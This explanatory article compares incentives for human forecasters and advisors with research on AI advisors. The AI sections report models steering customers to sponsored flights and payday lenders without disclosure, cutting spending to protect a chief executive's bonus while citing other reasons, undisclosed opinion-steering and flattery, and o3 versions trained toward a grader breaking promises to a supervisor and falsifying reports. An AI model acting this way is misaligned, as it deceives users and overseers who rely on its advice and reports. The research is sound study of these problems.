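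Many people also dislike risk, which gives them a reason to hedge. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst who believes the chance is 75% will earn $93.75 or $43.75 under the Brier-based payment if she reports it honestly, an average of $81.25. If she says 50%, she gets $75 for certain. A cautious enough analyst will take the $75, and the investor will learn nothing. In their model, multiplying all the payments by ten has the same effect as making the analyst ten times more averse to risk. An investor who raises the payments to encourage more research may therefore also encourage more hedging.

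Impatience can distort forecasts too. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers a forecaster who would rather have her reward sooner. Some questions can be settled early by only one of the possible outcomes. For example, a forecast on whether a merger will happen by December can be scored in March if the merger goes through then, but otherwise has to wait. A forecaster who values money in December 20% less than money in March, and believes the merger has a 70% chance, would do best to report about 74%.

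### Prizes for the best forecaster

Few people outside laboratories are paid according to proper scoring rules. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) report in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most organizations rank forecasters by score and reward those at the top. This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose two forecasters are competing for a single prize for accuracy, and they believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both are honest, the first will win only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she will win if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Her expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.16 to 0.18. An analyst who wants to look competent may agree with her colleagues for safety, but she gains nothing by matching them in a contest like this.

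A forecasting contest can reward entrants for anticipating their rivals' entries as well as the events themselves. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the website Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and one event, each starts with a 50% chance and gains or loses half the difference between their scores. The forecaster who believes 80% now expects a 50.5% chance if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 95%. The lottery makes honesty the best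 strategy, but its result is almost a coin toss. If the contest covers many unrelated events, the organizer can run a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster then becomes more likely to win as the number of events grows.

### Real money, play money and polls

Economists often credit prediction markets' accuracy to the money that traders can lose. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $100 if a team wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of $65 implies a 65% chance of winning.

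*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money market, TradeSports, with a play-money one, NewsFutures, on 208 American football games in the fall of 2003. On both sites the favorites won about as often as their prices implied. The average Brier score was 0.219 for the real-money market and 0.218 for the play-money market. Guessing 50% for every game would have scored 0.25. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human contestants. After 14 weeks the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market 12th.

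Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have canceled each other out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information. But a trader who inherited his wealth can also move a real-money price, whereas traders can only get rich in play money by predicting well. They also point out that football fans already study the teams for fun, that newspapers cover injuries, and that hardly anyone had a reason to lie. Money might matter more for a dull question that takes weeks of research.

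The play-money traders also had a stake in being right. They could not lose real money, but the most successful could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and the traders cared about their standing. The study compared two kinds of stake in being right, so it does not show how people forecast when they have none.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a much larger experiment on forecasting political and economic events. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market or to a prediction poll, in which forecasters state probabilities. They ranked the traders by earnings and the poll members by Brier score. Over two years and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the poll's forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with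 good records, and corrected the average for over- or underconfidence.

The polls' advantage over the markets was largest at the start of long-running questions. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the comparison left out the "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants, so the advantage did not depend on a few exceptional forecasters. Some of it may have come from collaboration, because team members could share what they knew. A market automatically gives more weight to people who bet more, but the experiment suggests that a client can do at least as well by asking people what they think and tracking who has been right.

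*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that market prices combined with people's stated beliefs were more accurate than prices alone. Prices did not reflect everything people knew, even though they could have profited by trading on it.

Paying for advice can also produce more of it without improving it. Chen, Hu and Huang (2019), in *Monetary Incentive and Stock Opinions on Social Media*, studied payments to amateur analysts who post stock opinions online. The payments led the analysts to write more and attracted more interest from readers, but did not make their recommendations better or worse.

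### Answering to an audience

A forecaster who earns nothing for accuracy may still have to explain herself to a boss or a client, which psychologists call accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that the effect depends heavily on the audience. People tend to adopt their audience's view when they know it, which saves effort and avoids an argument, and to think harder when they don't, because they have to prepare for objections from any direction.

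Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when people respect the audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. People also have to know before they make up their minds that they will be answerable. An advisor who learns only afterward that she must explain herself can spend her effort defending her first opinion. Timing also mattered in *Bribing the Self*, where a commission swayed advisors more when they learned of it before looking at the investments.

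Professionals can also respond badly to an audience whose views they know. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what would be acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A client may therefore get a more accurate assessment of a fund if he doesn't first tell his advisor that he likes it.

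### Judging the result or the reasoning

An employer also has to decide whether to judge a forecaster by how accurate her forecasts turn out to be (outcome accountability) or by how she reached them (process accountability). Many psychologists have preferred process accountability, because pressure to deliver results can make people anxious and lead them to think less carefully. Process accountability also doesn't punish forecasters for bad luck.

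Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this over ten months in a tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All 1,850 people in the main experiment had the same training. It taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened in the past. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three systems:

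- The outcome group received Brier scores.
- The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it depended on habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half depended on how useful other forecasters found their written explanations.
- The hybrid group received both scores, with equal weight.

The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast. Chang and colleagues add the squared gaps for every possible answer, so their scores run from 0 to 2 and, on a yes-or-no question, are twice as large as the scores above. The last two rows come from a separate comparison with other forecasters.

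| Judged on | Average Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Outcome and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |
| *Separate comparison:* outcome | 0.282 |
| *Separate comparison:* nothing | 0.411 |

The outcome group, whose members were rewarded for accuracy, was the most accurate. Its lead over the process group, whose members were rewarded for following guidelines on good practice, grew during the season. For individual forecasters, the difference between these two groups was small, and it was absent on early questions. Chang and colleagues think the process group stuck to the guidelines, while the outcome group kept experimenting until it found what worked. In every group, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate.

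The gap in the last two rows is much larger. It is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing forecasters who had a stake in accuracy with forecasters who had none, but it is also the least reliable result. Chang and colleagues say that the two groups were not well matched, because the forecasters with no stake also had no training and no feedback. Training is probably not the reason for the gap, since another group of untrained forecasters who were judged on outcomes did about as well as the trained group judged the same way. Feedback could be, since forecasters don't improve much without learning which of their forecasts were wrong.

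Process accountability did make forecasters more useful to other people. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group wrote the explanation. The hybrid system therefore lost little accuracy and kept most of the persuasiveness. Persuasiveness matters for an advisor because clients don't benefit from a correct forecast they don't believe.

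The tournament suited outcome accountability well because it had many questions with clear answers, most of them known within months. A client choosing a fund for 20 years cannot wait that long to judge his advisor by the result, so he has little choice but to ask how she compared the fees.

### Analysts who own the shares they rate

An analyst who owns stock in a company she covers bears the same losses as investors who follow her advice, so she has good reason to study the company carefully. But if she talks up the price and then sells, she can profit even when her advice is wrong.

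Chan, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Analysts' stock ownership and stock recommendations*, found that analysts put more effort into covering companies whose shares they owned and made more informative recommendations about them, but they set more optimistic price targets. According to a summary of the research on the legal site freewritings.law (2018), which describes reports from 74 firms between 2003 and 2012, these targets were also less accurate. Analysts who owned shares made earnings forecasts that were neither more accurate nor more optimistic than other analysts'.

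In the formula for a side stake, exaggeration depends on how large the side stake is compared with the penalty for being wrong. This may explain why the bias appeared in price targets but not in earnings forecasts. A high price target can help raise the price of the analyst's own shares, and few people check it a year later. An earnings forecast probably does less for the share price and is easier to check. This is only an interpretation, since the study did not measure either stake.

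Ownership may not explain all of the extra effort, because the analysts who owned shares also tended to be more experienced, to have more accurate records, and to work for smaller firms that did no underwriting for the companies they covered. Their reports were "informative" in the sense that share prices moved more when they were published, which shows that investors believed the reports but not necessarily that the reports were right.

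Studies of amateurs have the same limitation. Campbell, DeAngelis and Moon (2019), in *Skin in the game*, examined writers on the investment site Seeking Alpha and found that the writers' positions in a stock contributed to its return around the time an article appeared, even after accounting for what the article said. *Social media analysts and sell-side analyst research* infers that articles with disclosed positions are "presumably" of higher quality. But readers may buy a stock because they trust a writer who has bought it, and their purchases would raise the price whether or not the article was any good.

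The professional analysts' handling of their own shares gives more reason for doubt. Chan and colleagues found that 56% of the owners gave up their holding while their "buy" recommendation was still in force. Bradley (2018) points out in *Discussion of “analyst stock ownership and stock recommendations”* that the rules prohibit analysts from trading against their own recommendations. Some may have needed the cash, but they no longer stood to lose anything if the shares fell.

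## Do AI advisors lean toward those who pay for or supervise them?

The language models behind chatbots can give advice as if they had a stake in it, even though they seem disinterested. Unlike an analyst who owns shares, a model has no money to lose, and it earns no commission.

Instructions can make an AI advisor lean toward whoever pays for or supervises it. The company that runs a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts and the user normally doesn't see, and the company can use it to favor a sponsor. Setting the model up as a particular manager's assistant can have a similar effect. Training can also skew the advice. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's answers and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scorer rewards something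 other than good advice, the model will tend to produce that instead. Whether the model wants anything matters little to the client, because the advice leans the same way.

### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of instructions on 23 models from seven families. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website, with system-prompt instructions to favor three sponsoring airlines. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, an average difference of about $750.

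Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight, and the researchers checked whether the model still brought up the sponsored one. The table shows results for five of the newer models. The last two columns are for models that reasoned before answering, and the ranges cover poorer and richer customers.

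| | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up unasked | Did not disclose the sponsorship when bringing it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–55% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 93–94% | 81–84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–69% | 100% |

The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. The models misled customers mainly by leaving out information, like the woman in Williams's example who says that someone has been opening your mail but not that it was her. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive sponsored flight, but it never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned that flight. It almost never recommended the flight when it reasoned at length first, which implies that it did so about 56% of the time when it answered at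 once.

The website instructed the models much as a store might instruct a sales clerk, but its request alone does not explain the results. Wu and colleagues worded the request as a suggestion, so that a model could put the customer first without disobeying, and some models did. Still, it is hard to separate a model's willingness to follow a sponsor's wishes from its willingness to follow instructions in general, which is usually what makes it useful.

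When the system prompt told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

### Richer and poorer customers

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49%. The rates were 65% and 8% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 97% and 35% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it to both groups at nearly the same rate.

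The models had to infer wealth from the customer's job, and the two groups also had different reasons to travel. The surgeons and lawyers were going to a concert, a professional retreat or a vacation, while the warehouse workers and single parents had an urgent problem. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the purpose of the trip. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models exactly how much money the customer had, and most models still gave different advice depending on the amount. An extra $750 hurts a surgeon less, but she gets nothing for the money and would have no reason to suspect that her job had affected the advice.

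Even when the customer could not afford either flight, the models recommended the more expensive one about 31% of the time.

The most worrying results concerned payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high interest. Users asked what to do when they urgently needed money, for example to buy insulin for a younger brother. The system prompt instructed the model to promote two payday lenders if it judged this necessary for the user's benefit. Of the ten models Wu and colleagues tested, nine suggested the lenders more than 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time.

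### Asking for a table

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on 12 models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers also tried adding a sentence to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added to the customer's message | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
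|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking the model to be independent worked worst. Telling it how to choose worked much better, probably because a model that has to pick the cheapest flight has little room to favor a sponsor. The instruction to pick the cheapest flight did nearly as well by itself as it did combined with the table, though the study's title credits the table. A customer who cares about more than price would have to know to supply a different rule.

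Maier and colleagues tried these requests only on flights. In the payday-loan test, without any added request, the two OpenAI models promoted a loan in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender or mentioned payday loans, even to warn against them. They estimate that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to be sure. They expect comparison tables to help little here, because someone who needs money for insulin cannot shop around. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

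The size of a side stake seems to affect a model's advice less than a human advisor's. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the website would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on the sponsored ticket. How often the model recommended that ticket varied by only a few percentage points across the three commissions, but it rose from 10–15% to about 90% when the customer's wealth was raised from $500 to $200,000. A client who knows a paid forecaster's side stake can correct for her exaggeration, but this would not work with an advisor that favors the sponsored ticket about equally for a commission of $12 and one of $240.

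The exact rates in these studies are somewhat uncertain because other language models classified the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 flight recommendations, one classified 47% as favoring the sponsor and another 71%. The three models' results were much closer on the effect of asking for a table.

### Ads in ChatGPT and a newer test

Companies have since released newer versions of most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, and advertising in chatbots has become a large business. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at their current rate and helping to pay for the free version. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad service, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT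 Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a specialized language model infers from the conversation what the user is looking for, runs an auction among advertisers and places the ads. In October OpenAI introduced a format that shows product pictures with a "Learn more" button (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). A user can recognize an ad like this and discount it. Wu and colleagues tested a sponsor's influence on the advice itself, which is harder to notice, so their results do not show that ChatGPT's answers favor its advertisers. The results apply more directly to shopping and travel sites, where the company that earns the commission also writes the assistant's instructions.

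A sponsor could also influence the questions an assistant asks. Suppose one pair of headphones sounds better, another is more comfortable, and their batteries last equally long. If the comfortable pair is sponsored, the assistant can ask whether the customer cares more about comfort or battery life. A customer who cares most about sound may truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant will then recommend the wrong pair, seemingly based on the customer's own preference.

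*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, and simulated customers. The model asked the customer one question, and a separate recommender that did not know about the sponsor chose a product based on the answer. After neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. The figure was still 40% when Li told the model that the platform would benefit from one product but that the model should stay helpful. It rose to 70% only when Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's.

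The second result is encouraging, but Li's mild instruction never asked the model to favor anyone, so the result does not show that newer models resist sponsors better than older ones. The test was also small, and all the products followed one simple pattern. Its more useful finding may be that the manipulation was hard to detect. Another model reviewed 20 of the conversations that contained slanted questions and judged every recommendation consistent with what the customer had said, although five of those customers had ended up with a clearly worse choice.

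Li also describes two experiments by Francesco Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Many more people picked randomly chosen e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. The participants were not significantly less likely to prefer their book to $1, so the experiments do not show that the persuasion left them worse off.

### Reporting to the chief executive

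A model may also favor its supervisor without being told to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) ran 5,757 trials in which one of eight models advised a fictional company on whether to keep funding a project. The model learned that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $30,000 below this target in half the trials and $40,000 above it in the other half. Cutting the project, either a $75,000 research program or an $80,000 marketing campaign, would make up the shortfall but could reduce the company's future sales.

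Two sentences in the system prompt varied, telling the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board of directors or an outside auditor. All the models were also told to be objective and to consider the company's long-term value.

Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the spending when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe. That is about $6,000 of the research program's $75,000. The increase was 3.5 points for models that reported to the board and 4.3 points for those that reported to the auditor. Some increase may be reasonable, since anyone might economize when income is about to fall short of a target. For this reason, So and Imas treat only the extra cutting under the chief executive as loyalty.

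This extra cutting was 3.8 points compared with the auditor, but the evidence for it is weak. If the reporting line made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time (*p* = 0.065). The evidence is somewhat stronger for the comparison with the board and the auditor combined (4.2 points, *p* = 0.027), but So and Imas did not adjust for making several comparisons.

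Two further tests make loyalty more plausible. In one, a placebo, the models advised on an equipment purchase that would not affect operating income under the accounting rules. The risk to the bonus made no detectable difference to their recommendations, whoever they reported to. In the other, all the models reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The risk to the bonus increased cutting by 12.2 points when the bonus was his and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although only four models took part.

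In a later experiment, So and Imas told the models how much future value the company would lose by cutting the research program. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor was then 7.8 points, but most of it arose because models that reported to the auditor cut less when the bonus was at risk. The 7.8-point gap excludes one model, DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas left out after seeing that its results pointed strongly the other way. With it included, the gap was 4.2 points.

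In the main experiment, five of the eight models cut significantly more, by 9.5 to 18.8 points, for the chief executive when his bonus was at risk. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant effect. The five-in-eight result can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because So and Imas chose the models partly for how they expected each to respond. They call all eight "frontier" models, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had already released newer models when the main trials took place in April 2026.

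The models' explanations were sometimes misleading. In one trial, the model calculated in its written reasoning that ending the research program would secure the bonus, but added that the bonus should not drive the decision. It then recommended that the chief executive end the program because of "high execution risk", and did not mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that the omission does not prove concealment, because a short explanation always leaves things out. The chief executive would still have read the recommendation as an impartial business judgment.

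The results resemble adversarial allegiance in expert witnesses, whose fee did not depend on their findings either. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested legal roles more directly by having two older models, o1 and Llama 3.3, summarize 200 Swiss court rulings. When o1 wrote as a defense attorney, its summaries scored about half a point higher on a 10-point scale of bias than when it wrote as a judge, but its instructions had asked for arguments that supported the client. The prosecutor role is a fairer test because Swiss law requires prosecutors to consider evidence on both sides, and the instructions included this duty. Summaries written in that role scored only 0.15 points higher than the judge's.

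So and Imas also tried to remove the bias by adding a sentence to the system prompt. Telling the model to consider everyone with an interest in the company, instead of only its supervisor, had almost no effect. Telling it to identify any conflicts of interest before making a recommendation reduced the effect of the bonus by about a quarter, which could easily be chance. Naming the conflict and stating that the $250,000 bonus must not influence the recommendation cut the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. However, this requires whoever writes the prompt to know about the conflict already, and the person best placed to know is often the supervisor who benefits from it.

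### Steering users toward the model's own opinion

A model can also steer a user when no sponsor or supervisor is involved. In *Advising or Convincing*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 questions with no agreed answer to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The topics ranged from student debt to wedding etiquette. The researchers made each model choose a side several times and treated its usual choice as its opinion. Then, in new conversations, they asked it for advice on behalf of users who leaned one way or the other.

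Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where +4 means the reply strongly supports the side the model had chosen. Suppose a user who leans toward that side gets a reply that scores +3, and a user who leans against it gets one that scores +1. The average, 2, measures how much the model's own opinion shapes its advice. Half the difference, 1, measures how much the user's opinion does. An advisor who only told people what they wanted to hear would score 0 on the first measure and 4 on the second.

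When Pradhan and colleagues asked the models to argue for a given side, all six came close to 0 and 4, so they could set their own opinions aside. They did so less when users asked for help thinking a question through. If the user leaned against the model's choice, 46% of the replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% if the user agreed with it. Of these one-sided criticisms, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42% of its one-sided criticisms and Grok 4.6 in 1%.

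Since these questions have no agreed answers, the study cannot show that the advice was wrong. Good advisors also challenge their clients, and they often give their reasons without adding "in my opinion." Che and Kartik found that a client should prefer an advisor who disagrees with him a little, but in their model he knows that she disagrees and can allow for what she may be leaving out. People using a chatbot usually don't know which side it would have chosen.

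A model's maker can also have an interest in the answer. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), by Jan Betley and colleagues, a user with a job offer asks for research papers from two companies, and the model's maker is an interested party. The researchers check whether the model mentions this conflict of interest and whether it admits to acting on it. According to Pradhan and colleagues, the study found overall that a model's values can shape the information it provides without the model telling the user.

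### Telling users what they want to hear

Some models have the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is the tendency to say what a user or supervisor would like to hear. On questions of public policy, three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, mostly adopted the user's position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer avoided both faults on these questions by reaching no verdict in about 88% of their replies, which is safe but may not help someone who has to decide.

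The sycophantic models still had a preferred side. Pradhan and colleagues used a probe, a simple statistical test, to read a model's internal activity. On policy questions, Ministral sided with its users almost every time, yet in 88% of cases the probe could tell which side Ministral itself would have chosen, compared with 53% for a baseline guess. If that choice counts as the model's opinion, its advice was insincere in roughly the way a flatterer's is. However, the probe may partly detect something else, such as the model's general manner as an assistant.

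Cho and colleagues note that researchers often trace sycophancy to training in which people rate the model's answers, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A human advisor who hopes to keep a client has a similar reason to be agreeable. Warning users may not help much. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study in which telling users that a system was sycophantic changed what they thought of it but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. Disclosure also did not protect clients in the coin experiment.

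### Pleasing the grader

When humans rate a model's answers in training, the user's approval and the grader's are nearly the same thing, but in other kinds of training they can conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model side with its grader against the people it is supposed to serve. The researchers, who were at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run.

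A model that does whatever its grader rewards will behave like an honest model when the grader rewards honesty, so the two are hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. A model that follows only its developers' wishes should be more honest in the first case, and one that follows the grader should be more honest in the second.

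Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also used documents about harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or company leaders, while their choices between users and leaders changed much less. The trend was clear in some kinds of programming task but uncertain in others.

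These versions of o3 had not gone through safety training, so the results do not describe the model OpenAI released, and o3 is now old. But newer models also show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was taking a grader into account, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

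Because the model's training depends on the grader's scores, the model has something close to a stake in its answers. This works like an accuracy stake if the grader compares each answer with the truth. But if the grader can only judge whether an answer looks right, it rewards plausible answers even when they are wrong, just as the auditors in Gujarat could satisfy the regulator with a plausible figure. In the promise experiment, the late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when its training documents described a grader that rewards honesty. That honesty may, however, last only as long as the model expects honesty to score well.

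## How can an AI advisor's forecasts be scored?

An AI advisor's forecasts are easier to grade than most of its other answers, because the outcome eventually becomes known. Forecasts also make it possible to compare AI systems directly with people, since both can answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were exceptionally accurate. An early update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google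 DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts in this comparison all date from 2024. The institute adjusts for their age but says the adjustment grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the current price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who simply repeated that price would score 70.9 on these questions, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than repeating the price.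 The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, because it hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team and those of the ten best bots into another. The bot team trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. By summer the gap was 0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), and two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 94% of the time. Four professionals still outranked every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

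In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, a bot was leading on August 20, 2026, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. These standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with one of the companies that entered. The strongest systems add their own research tools to ordinary language models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

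The best AI systems are therefore roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions that settle within months, but a good market remains hard to beat. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four general models gave probabilities before each of the tournament's 104 matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting odds. All four favored the same result in 92% of matches, so a client who asks four chatbots for a forecast may learn little more than from asking one.

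### Using the score to train the model

A model cannot pay a penalty, but a score can change the model itself if developers use accuracy as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, as Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They noted that most popular tests of language models use the same scoring and give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". They proposed that tests announce a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right, because the average gain at 75% is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

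That would tell a client whether the model's confidence had passed a threshold, but a probability would tell him more. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state an answer and a confidence *q*, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of *p*, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

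The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, would not work here. It penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it, which would earn zero.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The table shows the results. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

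| | Right answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 46 points |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 21 points |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the model's overconfidence on the questions used in training, with almost no loss of right answers. On other subjects, its stated confidence was still off by 21 points, so a client could not rely on it.

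In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 computer-generated ones, all about real events with known outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 and its calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 6.2. Some of the improvement may have come from combining seven of the trained model's forecasts. Polymarket's own prices did better, with a Brier score of 0.151 and a calibration error of 4.3 points.

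The training also showed how easily a proper score can stop rewarding honest forecasts. The standard method compares the scores of several answers the model gives to one question and rescales the differences to a common size. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. The 100% answer has the better Brier score by 0.01 if the event happens and the worse one by 0.19 if it does not, so the honest answer scores better on average. After rescaling, however, the small gain counts as much as the large loss. The model is then rewarded for answering 100%, which scores better nine times out of ten, just as a contest with a single prize rewards exaggeration. With this method, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. When Turtel and colleagues removed the rescaling, the share fell to 8%, although the model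 then sometimes produced gibberish.

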